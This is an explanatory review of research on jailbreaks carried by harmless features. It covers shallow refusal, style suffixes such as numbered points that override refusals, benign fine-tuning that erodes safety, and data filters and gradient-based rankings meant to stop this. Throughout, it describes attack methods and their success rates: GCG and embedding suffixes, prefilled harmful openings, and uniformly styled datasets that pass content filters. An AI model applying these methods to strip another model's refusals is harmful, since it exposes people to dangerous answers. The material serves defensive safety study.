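# Data-based defenses against jailbreaks carried by harmless features

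## How a harmless response style can override a model's refusals

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a large language model to answer a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks contain nothing harmful themselves. A response style, such as answering everything in numbered points, can influence a model's output so strongly that the refusal never appears. The style can come from a string that someone adds to the prompt or from further training on harmless data. Data-based defenses try to prevent this by changing the training data, for instance by removing the examples that cause the problem or adding refusals that offset them.

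During pretraining, a language model learns to continue documents of every sort, including harmful ones, by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In safety training, developers then give the model good answers to imitate and reward it for answers that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, usually with a stock sentence. Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on their own examples to fit it to some task. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the wanted answer becomes more probable after each prompt. It is called benign when the data has no harmful content.

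Researchers score a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, according to some judge. The rate depends a good deal on the choice of judge. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed an early convention that counted an attack as a success whenever the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". That rule counts gibberish and unusually worded refusals as jailbreaks. For the language-model figures below, versions of GPT-4 read and rated each answer, which is a better method, though it still relies on one model to judge another.

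An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker appends to a request and optimizes to make the model comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for tokens that make an agreeable opening to the answer more likely. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can instead use an embedding suffix, which is a sequence of vectors fed directly to the model in place of the vectors it would look up for tokens. An embedding suffix is easier to optimize than a string, but nobody can type it into a chat window.

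### Refusal sits in the opening words

Safety training mainly changes the beginning of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) put 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and found that 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, so a few words of text had most of the effect of safety training.

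A harmful opening can also lead a safety-trained model to continue harmfully. When Qi and colleagues gave the model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it did so in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens in 57.0%. They also compared the safety-trained and base models' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed widely over the first few tokens and much less after that.

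Simple arithmetic explains why training can stop there. Call the request x and a harmful answer h, with first token h₁. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

If the first factor falls to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor stays at 1. Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. Human writers do not produce example answers that start explaining a crime and then break off to refuse, and a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever generates the harmful continuation that reward training would punish.

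A response style can override a model's refusals by determining how the answer opens. If the opening is not a refusal, little remains to stop the model from completing a harmful answer.

These measurements come from 2023 and 2024 models, and later work qualifies but does not overturn them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models still carry a clear internal signal of harm deep into a harmful answer. A simple linear classifier can detect this signal when the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn are inserted into the answer, but the signal is far less clear in the model's states at the answer's own tokens. The signal therefore does not steer the text, even though it is present. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) still treats shallow refusal as the usual result of standard safety training. It reports that ordering the training examples in stages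 strengthened the suppression of unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100 by a factor of 2.7, averaged over three models.

### Harmless fine-tuning weakens it

If refusal depends on a handful of tokens, later training can disturb it by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another ordinary dataset, raised the rates from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers from Llama-2, so careless settings account for some of the risk, but the Llama-2 figures above come from the officially recommended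 settings.

The 2023 study did not determine the cause. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. The 2024 paper adds that fine-tuning on openly harmful examples changes the first tokens of the answer most. Only six update steps raised the attack success rate (ASR) against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Alpaca mixes many tasks and styles, so a result on the whole dataset cannot show which part weakens a model's refusals. Identifying that part required isolating a single feature.

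### Suffixes that carry only a style

A feature is a regularity in text, or in a model's internal state, that influences what the model writes. Four researchers at Singapore Management University looked for prompt-independent features, which shape the answer in the same way whatever the request is. They wanted to know whether such a feature could be dominant and benign, meaning that it is harmless in itself but affects the output strongly enough to override refusal. They published the work as a preprint in October 2024, *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*, and then in conference proceedings as *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026).

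Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, had a model rewrite the answers in a single style, and removed anything harmful. They did this for two styles, verse and numbered points. For each style, they optimized one suffix to make the model produce the styled answer when the suffix was added to any of the prompts. The optimization used no harmful requests or answers. They then added each suffix to 500 harmless prompts, to see whether the style appeared, and to 520 harmful requests, to see whether the model complied.

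| Model | Style of embedding suffix | Harmless prompts that drew the style | ASR on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Poem | 96.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Numbered points | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Poem | 85.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Numbered points | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Poem | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Numbered points | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | Poem | 95.6% | 91.8% |
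| Vicuna-7B | Numbered points | 97.8% | 98.4% |

On Llama-2-7B, the poem and numbered-points suffixes both imposed their style on almost every harmless prompt, but the poem suffix left refusal nearly intact while the numbered-points suffix almost eliminated it. Inducing a style is therefore not enough to override refusal. On Mistral-7B, the poem suffix did override it, with a success rate of 89.0%, a difference Zhao and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker safety training. Whether a style overrides refusal thus depends on the model as well as the style, and a list of dangerous styles compiled on one model may be wrong for another. The successes also differed in how harmful the answers were. On a scale from 1 to 5, Mistral-7B's answers averaged 3.58 under the poem suffix and 4.94 under numbered points.

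Suffixes made of real tokens, which an outsider could type, did less well but ranked in the same order. On Llama-2-7B, the numbered-point string reached 67.8% and the poem string 0.0%. On Mistral-7B, they reached 88.3% and 66.8%.

Numbered points beat verse on the better-defended models, plausibly because the experiment defined them as more than a layout. The style included setting out procedures step by step, which is what many harmful requests ask for. Verse has no such tie to compliance, since a model can also write a refusal in verse. If this explanation is right, part of that 99.4% reflects a push towards explaining procedures, and formatting alone had a smaller effect than the figure suggests. A rigid layout with no procedural content would have been a useful control. The experiment also tested only two harmless styles, so it is hard to say how common dominant benign features are.

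The second experiment started instead with an ordinary attack, in which Zhao and colleagues optimized suffixes on 1,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. On Llama-2-7B, their best token suffix reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 77.8%, close to the 76.7% of the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes, and their best embedding suffix reached 100%. When they attached suffixes of this kind to harmless prompts, some gave the answers a distinct style. One produced answers written like programs in BASIC, an old programming language, and another made the model repeat its own phrases. Each style appeared in between 54% and 63% of harmless answers, and both suffixes had an ASR of about 90%.

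This part of the evidence is weaker than the first. The suffixes came from harmful answers, so compliance was in the optimization target from the start, and the style may be a by-product. One storytelling suffix had an attack success rate of 93.5% on Llama-2-7B, but the GPT-4 judge found stories in only 28.6% of its harmless answers. Other suffixes showed no style that the researchers could recognize. Attack suffixes can contain features that a human reader would notice, but the experiment does not establish that those features cause the attacks to succeed.

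### What the correlation measures

To put a number on dominance, Zhao and colleagues looked at the model's last hidden state, the long vector from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. They recorded this vector for the prompt alone (Hₚ), for the suffix alone (Hₛ) and for the two together (Hₚ₊ₛ). Then they computed the Pearson correlation between the combined vector and each of the others:

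r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

Here cov is the covariance of the two vectors' entries, and σ is the standard deviation of each vector's entries. A value of 1 means the entries have an exact, increasing linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation. A suffix counts as dominant when the combined state resembles the suffix's own state more than the prompt's.

| Suffix | Correlation with prompt alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
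|---|---|---|
| Meaningless filler | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Poem | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GCG, one suffix per prompt | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Numbered points | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Repetition | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| BASIC program | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one vector that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. With the poem suffix, the prompt alone accounts for about 90% of the variation in the combined state and the suffix alone for about 29%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. With numbered points, the prompt accounts for about 22% and the suffix for about 61%. With the BASIC suffix, the prompt accounts for roughly 3% and the suffix for 69%. The filler row shows that a suffix does not dominate merely because it comes at the end of the prompt.

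The pattern fits the hypothesis nicely. It cannot prove that the style causes the jailbreak, for several reasons.

The most obvious problem is circularity. When given a harmful prompt on its own, the model is about to write "I cannot". Any suffix that turns refusal into compliance, by whatever mechanism, has to move the model away from that state, which lowers the correlation with the prompt. A low correlation may therefore show little more than that the model did not refuse.

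The correlation in the BASIC row describes only the starting point of the answer. If the request were only 3% of what drives the whole answer, the model would write BASIC code unrelated to it. But about nine in ten harmful requests still got a harmful answer, and an answer counts only if it is an instance of the requested behavior. Information about the request must therefore reach the output some other way, most likely through the model's access to earlier tokens as it writes.

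The size of the correlation also doesn't track success closely. Numbered points, with a correlation of 0.78, had a higher ASR than the BASIC suffix, with 0.83. The poem and numbered-point values come from Llama-2-7B. The same two values for Mistral-7B, where the poem suffix succeeded, would test the measure better.

Controls and interventions give better evidence of cause. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compared one adversarial suffix with random suffixes of equal length on 128 harmful instructions. With the adversarial suffix, activation along an internal direction that mediates refusal fell to about the level seen on harmless instructions. The test covered only one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, but the random suffixes control for the effect of adding any text. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* intervened by weakening the influence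 of suffix tokens that draw unusually heavy attention, which cut attack success by up to 84%. Neither result depends on the suffix having a recognizable style.

### Where the hope for data comes from

The idea that better training data might help is older than chatbots. It comes from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with a change to the picture too small for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the fault lies largely in what the data offers. Take a two-class problem with labels y of +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any function that turns an image x into a number. The feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

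E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards usefulness and is blind to robustness. A classifier therefore picks up useful but brittle features, and the attacker flips those.

If so, a dataset without brittle features should yield a more robust classifier with the same training method. Ilyas and colleagues built one from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They first produced a robust model by adversarial training, which means training on attacks generated against the current model, paired with the right answer. Then, for each CIFAR-10 picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until its internal representation in the robust model matched the original's. They gave the new picture the original's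 label. It now had the features that the robust model relied on, while its other features came from the unrelated picture and no longer predicted the label.

Ordinary training on the original pictures gave 95.25% accuracy on clean test images, but only 4.49% under attacks of size 0.25 and 0.0% under attacks of size 0.5. Ordinary training on the new pictures gave 85.40% on clean images, 48.20% under the smaller attack and 21.85% under the larger. A control that constructed the pictures with an ordinary model instead of the robust one gave 0.82% accuracy under the smaller attack.

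So data alone can transmit robustness, which is rather surprising, but clean accuracy fell by ten points. Adversarial training applied directly reached 90.83%, 82.48% and 70.90% on the same three tests. Training on the curated dataset did worse on all three, and its accuracy under the larger attack was less than a third of that figure for adversarial training. Building the dataset also required an adversarially trained model, which was already the better classifier.

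Cleaner data is also unlikely to stop some attacks. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for sources of vulnerability other than the data, although *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes their 2019 account as purely data-based. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls one such source "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights that do not directly use any feature of the data.

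The analogy between image and language features is looser than the shared terms suggest. People cannot see the brittle features in the image experiments, whereas numbered points are visible, robust and useful, so a procedure that kept only robust features would keep them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied robust features that humans can recognize, and that brittle ones may also exist. Because developers want models that can write lists, a defense has to preserve the list format while preventing it from displacing refusal. This is harder to achieve with training data than removing a feature entirely.

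### Two routes, and which defenses reach them

A suffix added to a prompt can introduce a dominant feature into a model's answers without changing the model's weights. The developer does not see the suffix beforehand, so any protection from training must already be in the model. Adversarial training on optimized suffixes applies to this kind of attack, as does consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the plain one. Filtering a customer's fine-tuning data does not help, because the attack involves no fine-tuning.

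The same feature can enter through fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues found that training on their styled harmless answers could weaken refusal too. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but whoever runs it can inspect the data first. They can filter the data, screen it for examples whose effect inside the model resembles that of harmful ones, or mix in refusals written in the same style. These defenses depend on the trainer wanting the model to stay safe, and an attacker fine-tuning an open model can skip them all.

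Qi and colleagues (2024) proposed one defense against attacks at use and another against fine-tuning. For the first, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the attacker supplied the first five tokens of the answer, and from 65.6% to 19.0% against GCG suffixes on the AdvBench requests. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also lost less safety under later benign fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful data still defeated its safety training.

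"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" also proposes a defense for fine-tuning that leaves the data unchanged and adjusts the training objective to penalize changes to the first five tokens of the answer. After fine-tuning on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% under the usual objective, and the summaries were nearly as good. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the penalty lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy by about four points. Any data-based defense for fine-tuning has to compete with this method, which improves safety with a fairly small loss in task performance.

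Zhao and colleagues did not test any defenses on either route. They write that existing defenses are "likely inadequate", but this is a prediction, because the models they attacked had only their built-in safety training.

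## Training data that passes a content filter and still weakens refusals

The simplest data-based defense is to delete harmful examples before fine-tuning. A content filter, usually a classifier or another language model, rates each example and rejects the harmful ones. The filter takes little compute, and a company that trains models on customers' data can run it automatically. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check of uploaded data for four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails.

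Deleting openly harmful data is well worth doing. In *Accidental Misalignment*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on six datasets and attacked each resulting model with GCG and two other automated methods, using 80 harmful requests. The average attack success rate against the original model was 18.8%. Training on two openly harmful sets of about 5,000 examples each raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%, while training on harmless data (general instructions, engineering, law or cybersecurity) raised it only to between 20.0% and 21.7%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 7B showed the same pattern under one of the attacks. In this study, a filter that kept out the two harmful sets would have prevented nearly all of the damage.

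A content filter has to be thorough, because a small amount of data can undo a model's safeguards. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, ten training examples costing less than $0.20 were enough to compromise those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But even a filter that caught all harmful content would miss some data that severely damages safeguards.

### A thousand harmless examples in one style

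For their third experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned five models on sets of 1,000 harmless prompts and answers. The control set was a random draw from Alpaca. Each of the other four had a single style. The poems and numbered points were ordinary answers that a model had rewritten for the first experiment. To get the repetitive answers and BASIC programs, the researchers attached attack suffixes from the second experiment to harmless prompts and collected a model's responses. They screened the styled sets with GPT-4 and removed anything harmful.

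The two open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Llama-3 model that the paper calls Llama3-guard, were trained for 2,000 steps. The other three were OpenAI models, which were trained for three passes over the data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. All five had an ASR of 0% on the AdvBench requests before fine-tuning.

| Training set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-2 | Llama3-guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
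| Random Alpaca | 0.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Poems | 4.9% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Numbered points | 72.7% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 99.7% |
| Repetitive style | 73.5% | 70.2% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| BASIC style | 99.2% | 91.9% | 52.3% | 98.4% |

The fifth model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reached 12.1% after random data and 99.0% after numbered points.

The comparison is clearest on GPT-4o. Random examples left its refusals almost intact, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the number of examples can explain an attack success rate (ASR) of 72.7% or 99.2%. On Llama-2, random data alone raised the ASR by 20 percentage points, so part of the 80.4% after training on numbered points may come from the general effect of fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues had already measured.

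The BASIC set did the most damage to GPT-4o and the least of the three damaging sets to Llama-2. On the five-point harmfulness scale, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.78 after training on the BASIC set, and Llama-2's averaged 3.04. The most dangerous styles depend on the model, as with the suffixes. Zhao and colleagues give one figure for each combination of model and dataset and don't measure how much it varies between training runs, so gaps of a few points mean little. The gap between 0.5% and 72.7% is far too large for such variation to matter.

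### Why a filter has nothing to catch

A content filter checks examples one at a time, and a dataset passes when all of its examples pass. The filter was presumably right to pass each example in these datasets. A numbered list of tips for staying healthy, for instance, is harmless however strict the filter's threshold is.

The risk comes from what the examples have in common. During fine-tuning, each example i pushes the model's weights in some direction gᵢ. That push can be split into a part u that all the examples share, such as the push towards numbered points, and a part eᵢ that is peculiar to the example, such as its facts about vitamins. Over n examples, the total is:

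g₁ + … + gₙ = n·u + (e₁ + … + eₙ)

Over n examples, the shared part grows in proportion to n. If the parts specific to each example point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of n. With 1,000 examples, the shared part is 1,000 times as large as in a single example, while the rest is only about 32 times as large. Real training is messier, because the push towards a style weakens once the model has learned it. Still, this difference in growth explains how an influence too faint to notice in any one example can dominate the outcome.

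A shared style is not enough to cause the damage, though. The poems were also uniform, yet GPT-4o reached only 4.9% after training on them, and on both open models they did less harm than random data. The direction in which a shared style shifts the model must matter as well as the size of the shift, and the shift from verse seems to have little effect on refusal. The verse suffix had a similarly small effect on Llama-2's refusals.

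The poem result is also evidence against rejecting every dataset whose answers look too much alike. That rule would reject the poems and many ordinary customers' datasets, since OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* documentation page lists generating content in a specific format among the best uses of the method. The random Alpaca set, which has no uniform style, would pass and still raise Llama-2's ASR to 20.2%. Rewriting the answers in another format doesn't help a customer who wants the original one. A gentler rule might limit the share of styled examples, but every styled set in this experiment was styled throughout, so the results don't show where to set the limit.

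### Whether the origin of a style matters

Zhao and colleagues point out that both sets made with attack suffixes did severe damage, but only one of the two sets made by rewriting did. They infer that suffixes optimized on harmful data are more strongly correlated with harmfulness, and that the harmless answers produced with them keep some of that correlation.

The results give this interpretation little support. Averaged over the five models, the ASR was 85.4% after numbered points, 81.4% after the repetitive style and 86.7% after BASIC. The numbered-points style was found without harmful data, yet it weakened refusals about as much as the other two. The comparison has only two styles on each side, and verse is the exception among the four.

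A fairer test would keep the style the same and change what produced it. A model could be instructed to write BASIC-style answers, without an attack suffix. If training on those answers weakened refusals as much as training on the suffix-made ones, the style itself would be responsible. If it weakened them much less, the suffix-made answers would have to contain something else, perhaps subtle traces of the jailbroken state in which the model wrote them. Zhao and colleagues also found attack suffixes that produced no recognizable style, and training on answers made with those could show whether a visible style is needed to weaken refusals.

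If the style weakens refusals, a reviewer who knows the model can at least look for it, but if the cause is something human readers cannot recognize, neither a person nor a content classifier is likely to find it by reading the data.

### Deleting examples by length, tone and vocabulary

A filter could also use measurable traits of the text, such as answer length. Pandey and colleagues calculated 13 such measures for their six datasets and compared them with the ASR of the resulting models. Six measures correlated significantly with ASR. It was higher for datasets whose prompts were more toxic, more negative and more varied in vocabulary, and whose answers were longer, more toxic and less varied in vocabulary.

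These correlations are less reliable than they look. The published p-values, some below 0.001, match a sample of 18, which counts each of the six datasets once for each of the three attacks. But a dataset's average answer length is the same for every attack, so the 18 points aren't independent. With six independent points, even the strongest correlation, 0.714, would have a p-value above 0.1. Two of the six datasets were also openly harmful and had by far the highest ASRs, so almost any trait that sets those two apart will correlate with the ASR.

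The researchers then tried deleting examples from the cybersecurity set and the more damaging of the harmful sets. For each of the six traits, they removed the 20% of examples that ranked highest or lowest, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rest, and attacked the resulting model with PEZ, a method that uses gradients to search for effective prompts.

The results are relative changes, not percentage points. On the cybersecurity set, the ASR fell by 5.56%, from 22.5% to 21.25%. That is a drop from 18 successes to 17 out of 80 test requests. The original model also had 17 successes before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had added only one for deletion to remove.

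On the harmful set, deleting examples by prompt sentiment lowered the ASR the most, from 58.75% to 50% (from 47 of 80 requests to 40), a relative fall of 14.89%. Deleting by answer length gave the next largest fall, 8.51%, or four requests. The seven-request fall is only slightly more than one standard error if the runs with and without the sentiment deletion are treated as independent samples, and it was the best of six attempts. The most negative prompts in an openly harmful dataset are also likely to include some of its most harmful requests, in which case deleting them works partly as a crude content filter.

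Pandey and colleagues describe no control in which they deleted a random 20% of the examples. Without one, we can't tell whether the choice of examples mattered or whether deleting any 20% would have had the same effect. If anything, the cybersecurity results suggest the second explanation, since the ASR fell by one request whichever trait guided the deletion.

The version that Pandey, Simko and colleagues published as *Accidental Vulnerability* in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI replaces the deletion test with a mediation analysis. This analysis estimates how much of a trait's effect on the ASR passes through changes in the model's internal activations during training. For toxic prompts, the estimate is 0.82 out of a total effect of 0.88. All six total effects are only just significant, with p-values between 0.039 and 0.047, and the analysis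 still rests on the same six datasets. It may help explain how harmful data does its damage, but it does not test whether removing any examples would prevent that damage.

Even a well-supported version of this method would fail on the sets that Zhao and colleagues built. Deleting the highest-scoring 20% of examples can remove a trait concentrated in a few of them, but every answer in the numbered-points set is numbered, so deletion would leave 800 of the 1,000 numbered answers.

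### Testing the model after training

The damage shows up in the trained model, so a provider can test for it there. OpenAI evaluates each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any of them. Microsoft holds a simulated conversation with the fine-tuned model, looks for the same four kinds of harm as in its data check, and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds.

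Testing the model after training is in principle a much better defense against styled data than a content filter. After training on numbered points, GPT-4o answered about seven in ten harmful requests with no trick in the prompt, which a reasonable test should detect. Gaps in coverage could still be a problem. OpenAI has a category for advice on illicit acts, but Microsoft doesn't name fraud or hacking in any of its four categories, so a model whose refusals had weakened only on those topics might pass. Neither company reports in its documentation how often its checks catch a model that harmless data has weakened. The GPT-4o models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment finished training and answered harmful requests, so whatever checks OpenAI ran on them did not prevent their use.

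*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) provides more recent evidence from models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, including versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The examples in the adversarial training sets were individually harmless and passed content moderation, yet the finished models evaded existing defenses. This confirms that checking examples separately is inadequate. It is weaker evidence about tests on finished models, because some of the attacks used a cipher to conceal harmful text or a backdoor, meaning behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue. A test without the cue can easily miss such a model, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models complied with plain requests. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) also cites several demonstrations that entirely harmless data can weaken closed frontier models.

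Both kinds of check also stop legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft's service had rejected data for a classifier because it contained violence, even though the classifier needed those examples. Ayala's organization had permission to change the content filters on deployed models, but that did not help with the check on training data. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer said that the company's public moderation tool flagged very little in their file, and that OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe after they removed everything flagged.

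In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into step-by-step plans. The model failed OpenAI's post-training safety evaluation, although an earlier model trained on the same dataset with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests a false alarm. But written plans are close to the numbered, procedural style that weakened safety so much in the experiment, so it is also possible that the model became less safe. These individual complaints cannot show how common such errors are.

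OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's timeline, organizations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions will shut down eight days later, and outside researchers will then be unable to repeat that part of the experiment. People who fine-tune open models on their own machines have no provider to screen the data or test the result, so they have to do both themselves.

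A test of the finished model also comes too late to save the cost of the training run. The trainer bears that cost, or the provider does, as at Microsoft, which does not charge for models that fail. The result identifies the kind of harm but not the examples responsible, so a trainer who wants to repair a dataset of a thousand harmless-looking answers still has to find out which ones to remove.

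## Ranking harmless examples by their similarity to harmful ones

A trainer can search for those examples by comparing each one, inside the model, with openly harmful examples. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) developed two such comparisons, and later filters are mostly refinements of them or alternatives to them. The study used models from 2023 and early 2024. Other groups have since tried its rankings on newer models, with mixed results.

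Both comparisons need an anchor set, a small collection of harmful requests with answers. He and colleagues drew ten requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer, from the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. They paired the same ten requests with refusals to form a second anchor set. They then used keywords to remove openly harmful entries and safety-training examples from Alpaca and Dolly, and ranked the remaining examples.

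### Similar states and similar weight changes

Representation matching compares the model's internal states. For each example z, the method records the final hidden state at the last token of the answer, h(z), and measures its closeness to the state of a harmful example z′ by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(h(z), h(z′)) = h(z) · h(z′) / (‖h(z)‖ ‖h(z′)‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. For each harmful example in the anchor set, the method selects the harmless examples with the highest cosines. This takes little compute because the model only has to process each example once. However, two examples can produce similar states in the model but change its weights differently during training.

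Gradient matching compares the weight changes themselves. Let θ stand for the model's weights and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on example z, which is high when the model gives the example's answer a low probability. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the direction in which a change of weights raises that loss fastest. One training step on z therefore moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

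θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

If the step is small, a straight-line (first-order) approximation gives the new loss on some other example z′:

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ′ − θ)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the estimate on which the method rests:

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ)

The left side is the decrease in the loss on z′. Suppose z is a cake recipe and z′ is a harmful answer. If the inner product of their gradients is positive, a training step on the recipe makes the harmful answer more probable. If it is negative, the step makes the harmful answer less probable (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a survey of interpretability methods). Garima, Liu et al. (2020) introduced the idea in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, where they used saved copies of the model to track the effect of training examples through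 a whole training run. He et al. use only the model before fine-tuning.

They also changed the calculation to count the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, where it usually becomes clear whether the model will refuse. The new calculation averages the gradients in each anchor set, so each candidate needs only one comparison per set. It also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because the raw scores favored short answers.

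*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same bias in a related gradient score. More than 90% of the highest-scoring examples had very short answers. Models fine-tuned on very short answers comply with harmful requests, but their replies are too brief to be of much use.

Scaling turns the inner product into a cosine, which measures only direction and no longer estimates how far the loss will fall. An example that would change the weights a lot therefore ranks no higher than one that would change them slightly in the same direction.

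The estimate also assumes a single training step on a single example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained for 25 steps, making five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20. They found that selected examples did much less damage in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20, and suggest that small batches fit the method's assumption better. But with the number of passes fixed, larger batches also mean fewer steps, which could explain the result just as well.

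### Subtracting the similarity to refusals

A harmful answer and a refusal of the same request have a lot in common. They follow the same words, concern the same subject and use the same language. Training on a harmless example might make both of them more probable, and then the model's behavior depends on which gains more. For gradients, He and colleagues therefore subtract the similarity to the refusing anchor from the similarity to the harmful one:

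score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the candidate's scaled gradient, and the other two vectors are the anchor averages. A made-up example in two dimensions shows how much the subtraction can matter. Let the harmful anchor be (1, 0) and the refusing anchor be (0.6, 0.8), and take two candidates, A and B, whose scaled gradients also have length 1.

| Candidate | Similarity to harmful anchor | Similarity to refusing anchor | Two-sided score |
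|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.16 |
| B = (0.6, −0.8) | 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.88 |

A looks more dangerous than B on the one-sided score, 0.8 to 0.6. But A is even closer to the refusing anchor, so training on it should strengthen refusals more than harmful answers. Training on B should strengthen harmful answers and weaken refusals, and the two-sided score ranks B as much more dangerous.

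The score can also be written as g(z) · (g_harm − g_safe). The subtraction cancels whatever the two anchors share and leaves the direction from refusing these requests to answering them. In the example, that direction is (0.4, −0.8).

### A hundred examples at a time

To test the rankings, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 examples at the top or bottom of each ranking and then gave it the 520 AdvBench requests. GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning a full and detailed answer, counted as a successful attack. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. The figures are averages of five runs.

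| Fine-tuning data | ASR with Alpaca | ASR with Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Top 100 by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Top 100 by one-sided gradient score | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Bottom 100 by one-sided gradient score | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| Top 100 by two-sided gradient score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Bottom 100 by two-sided gradient score | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% | 44.8% |

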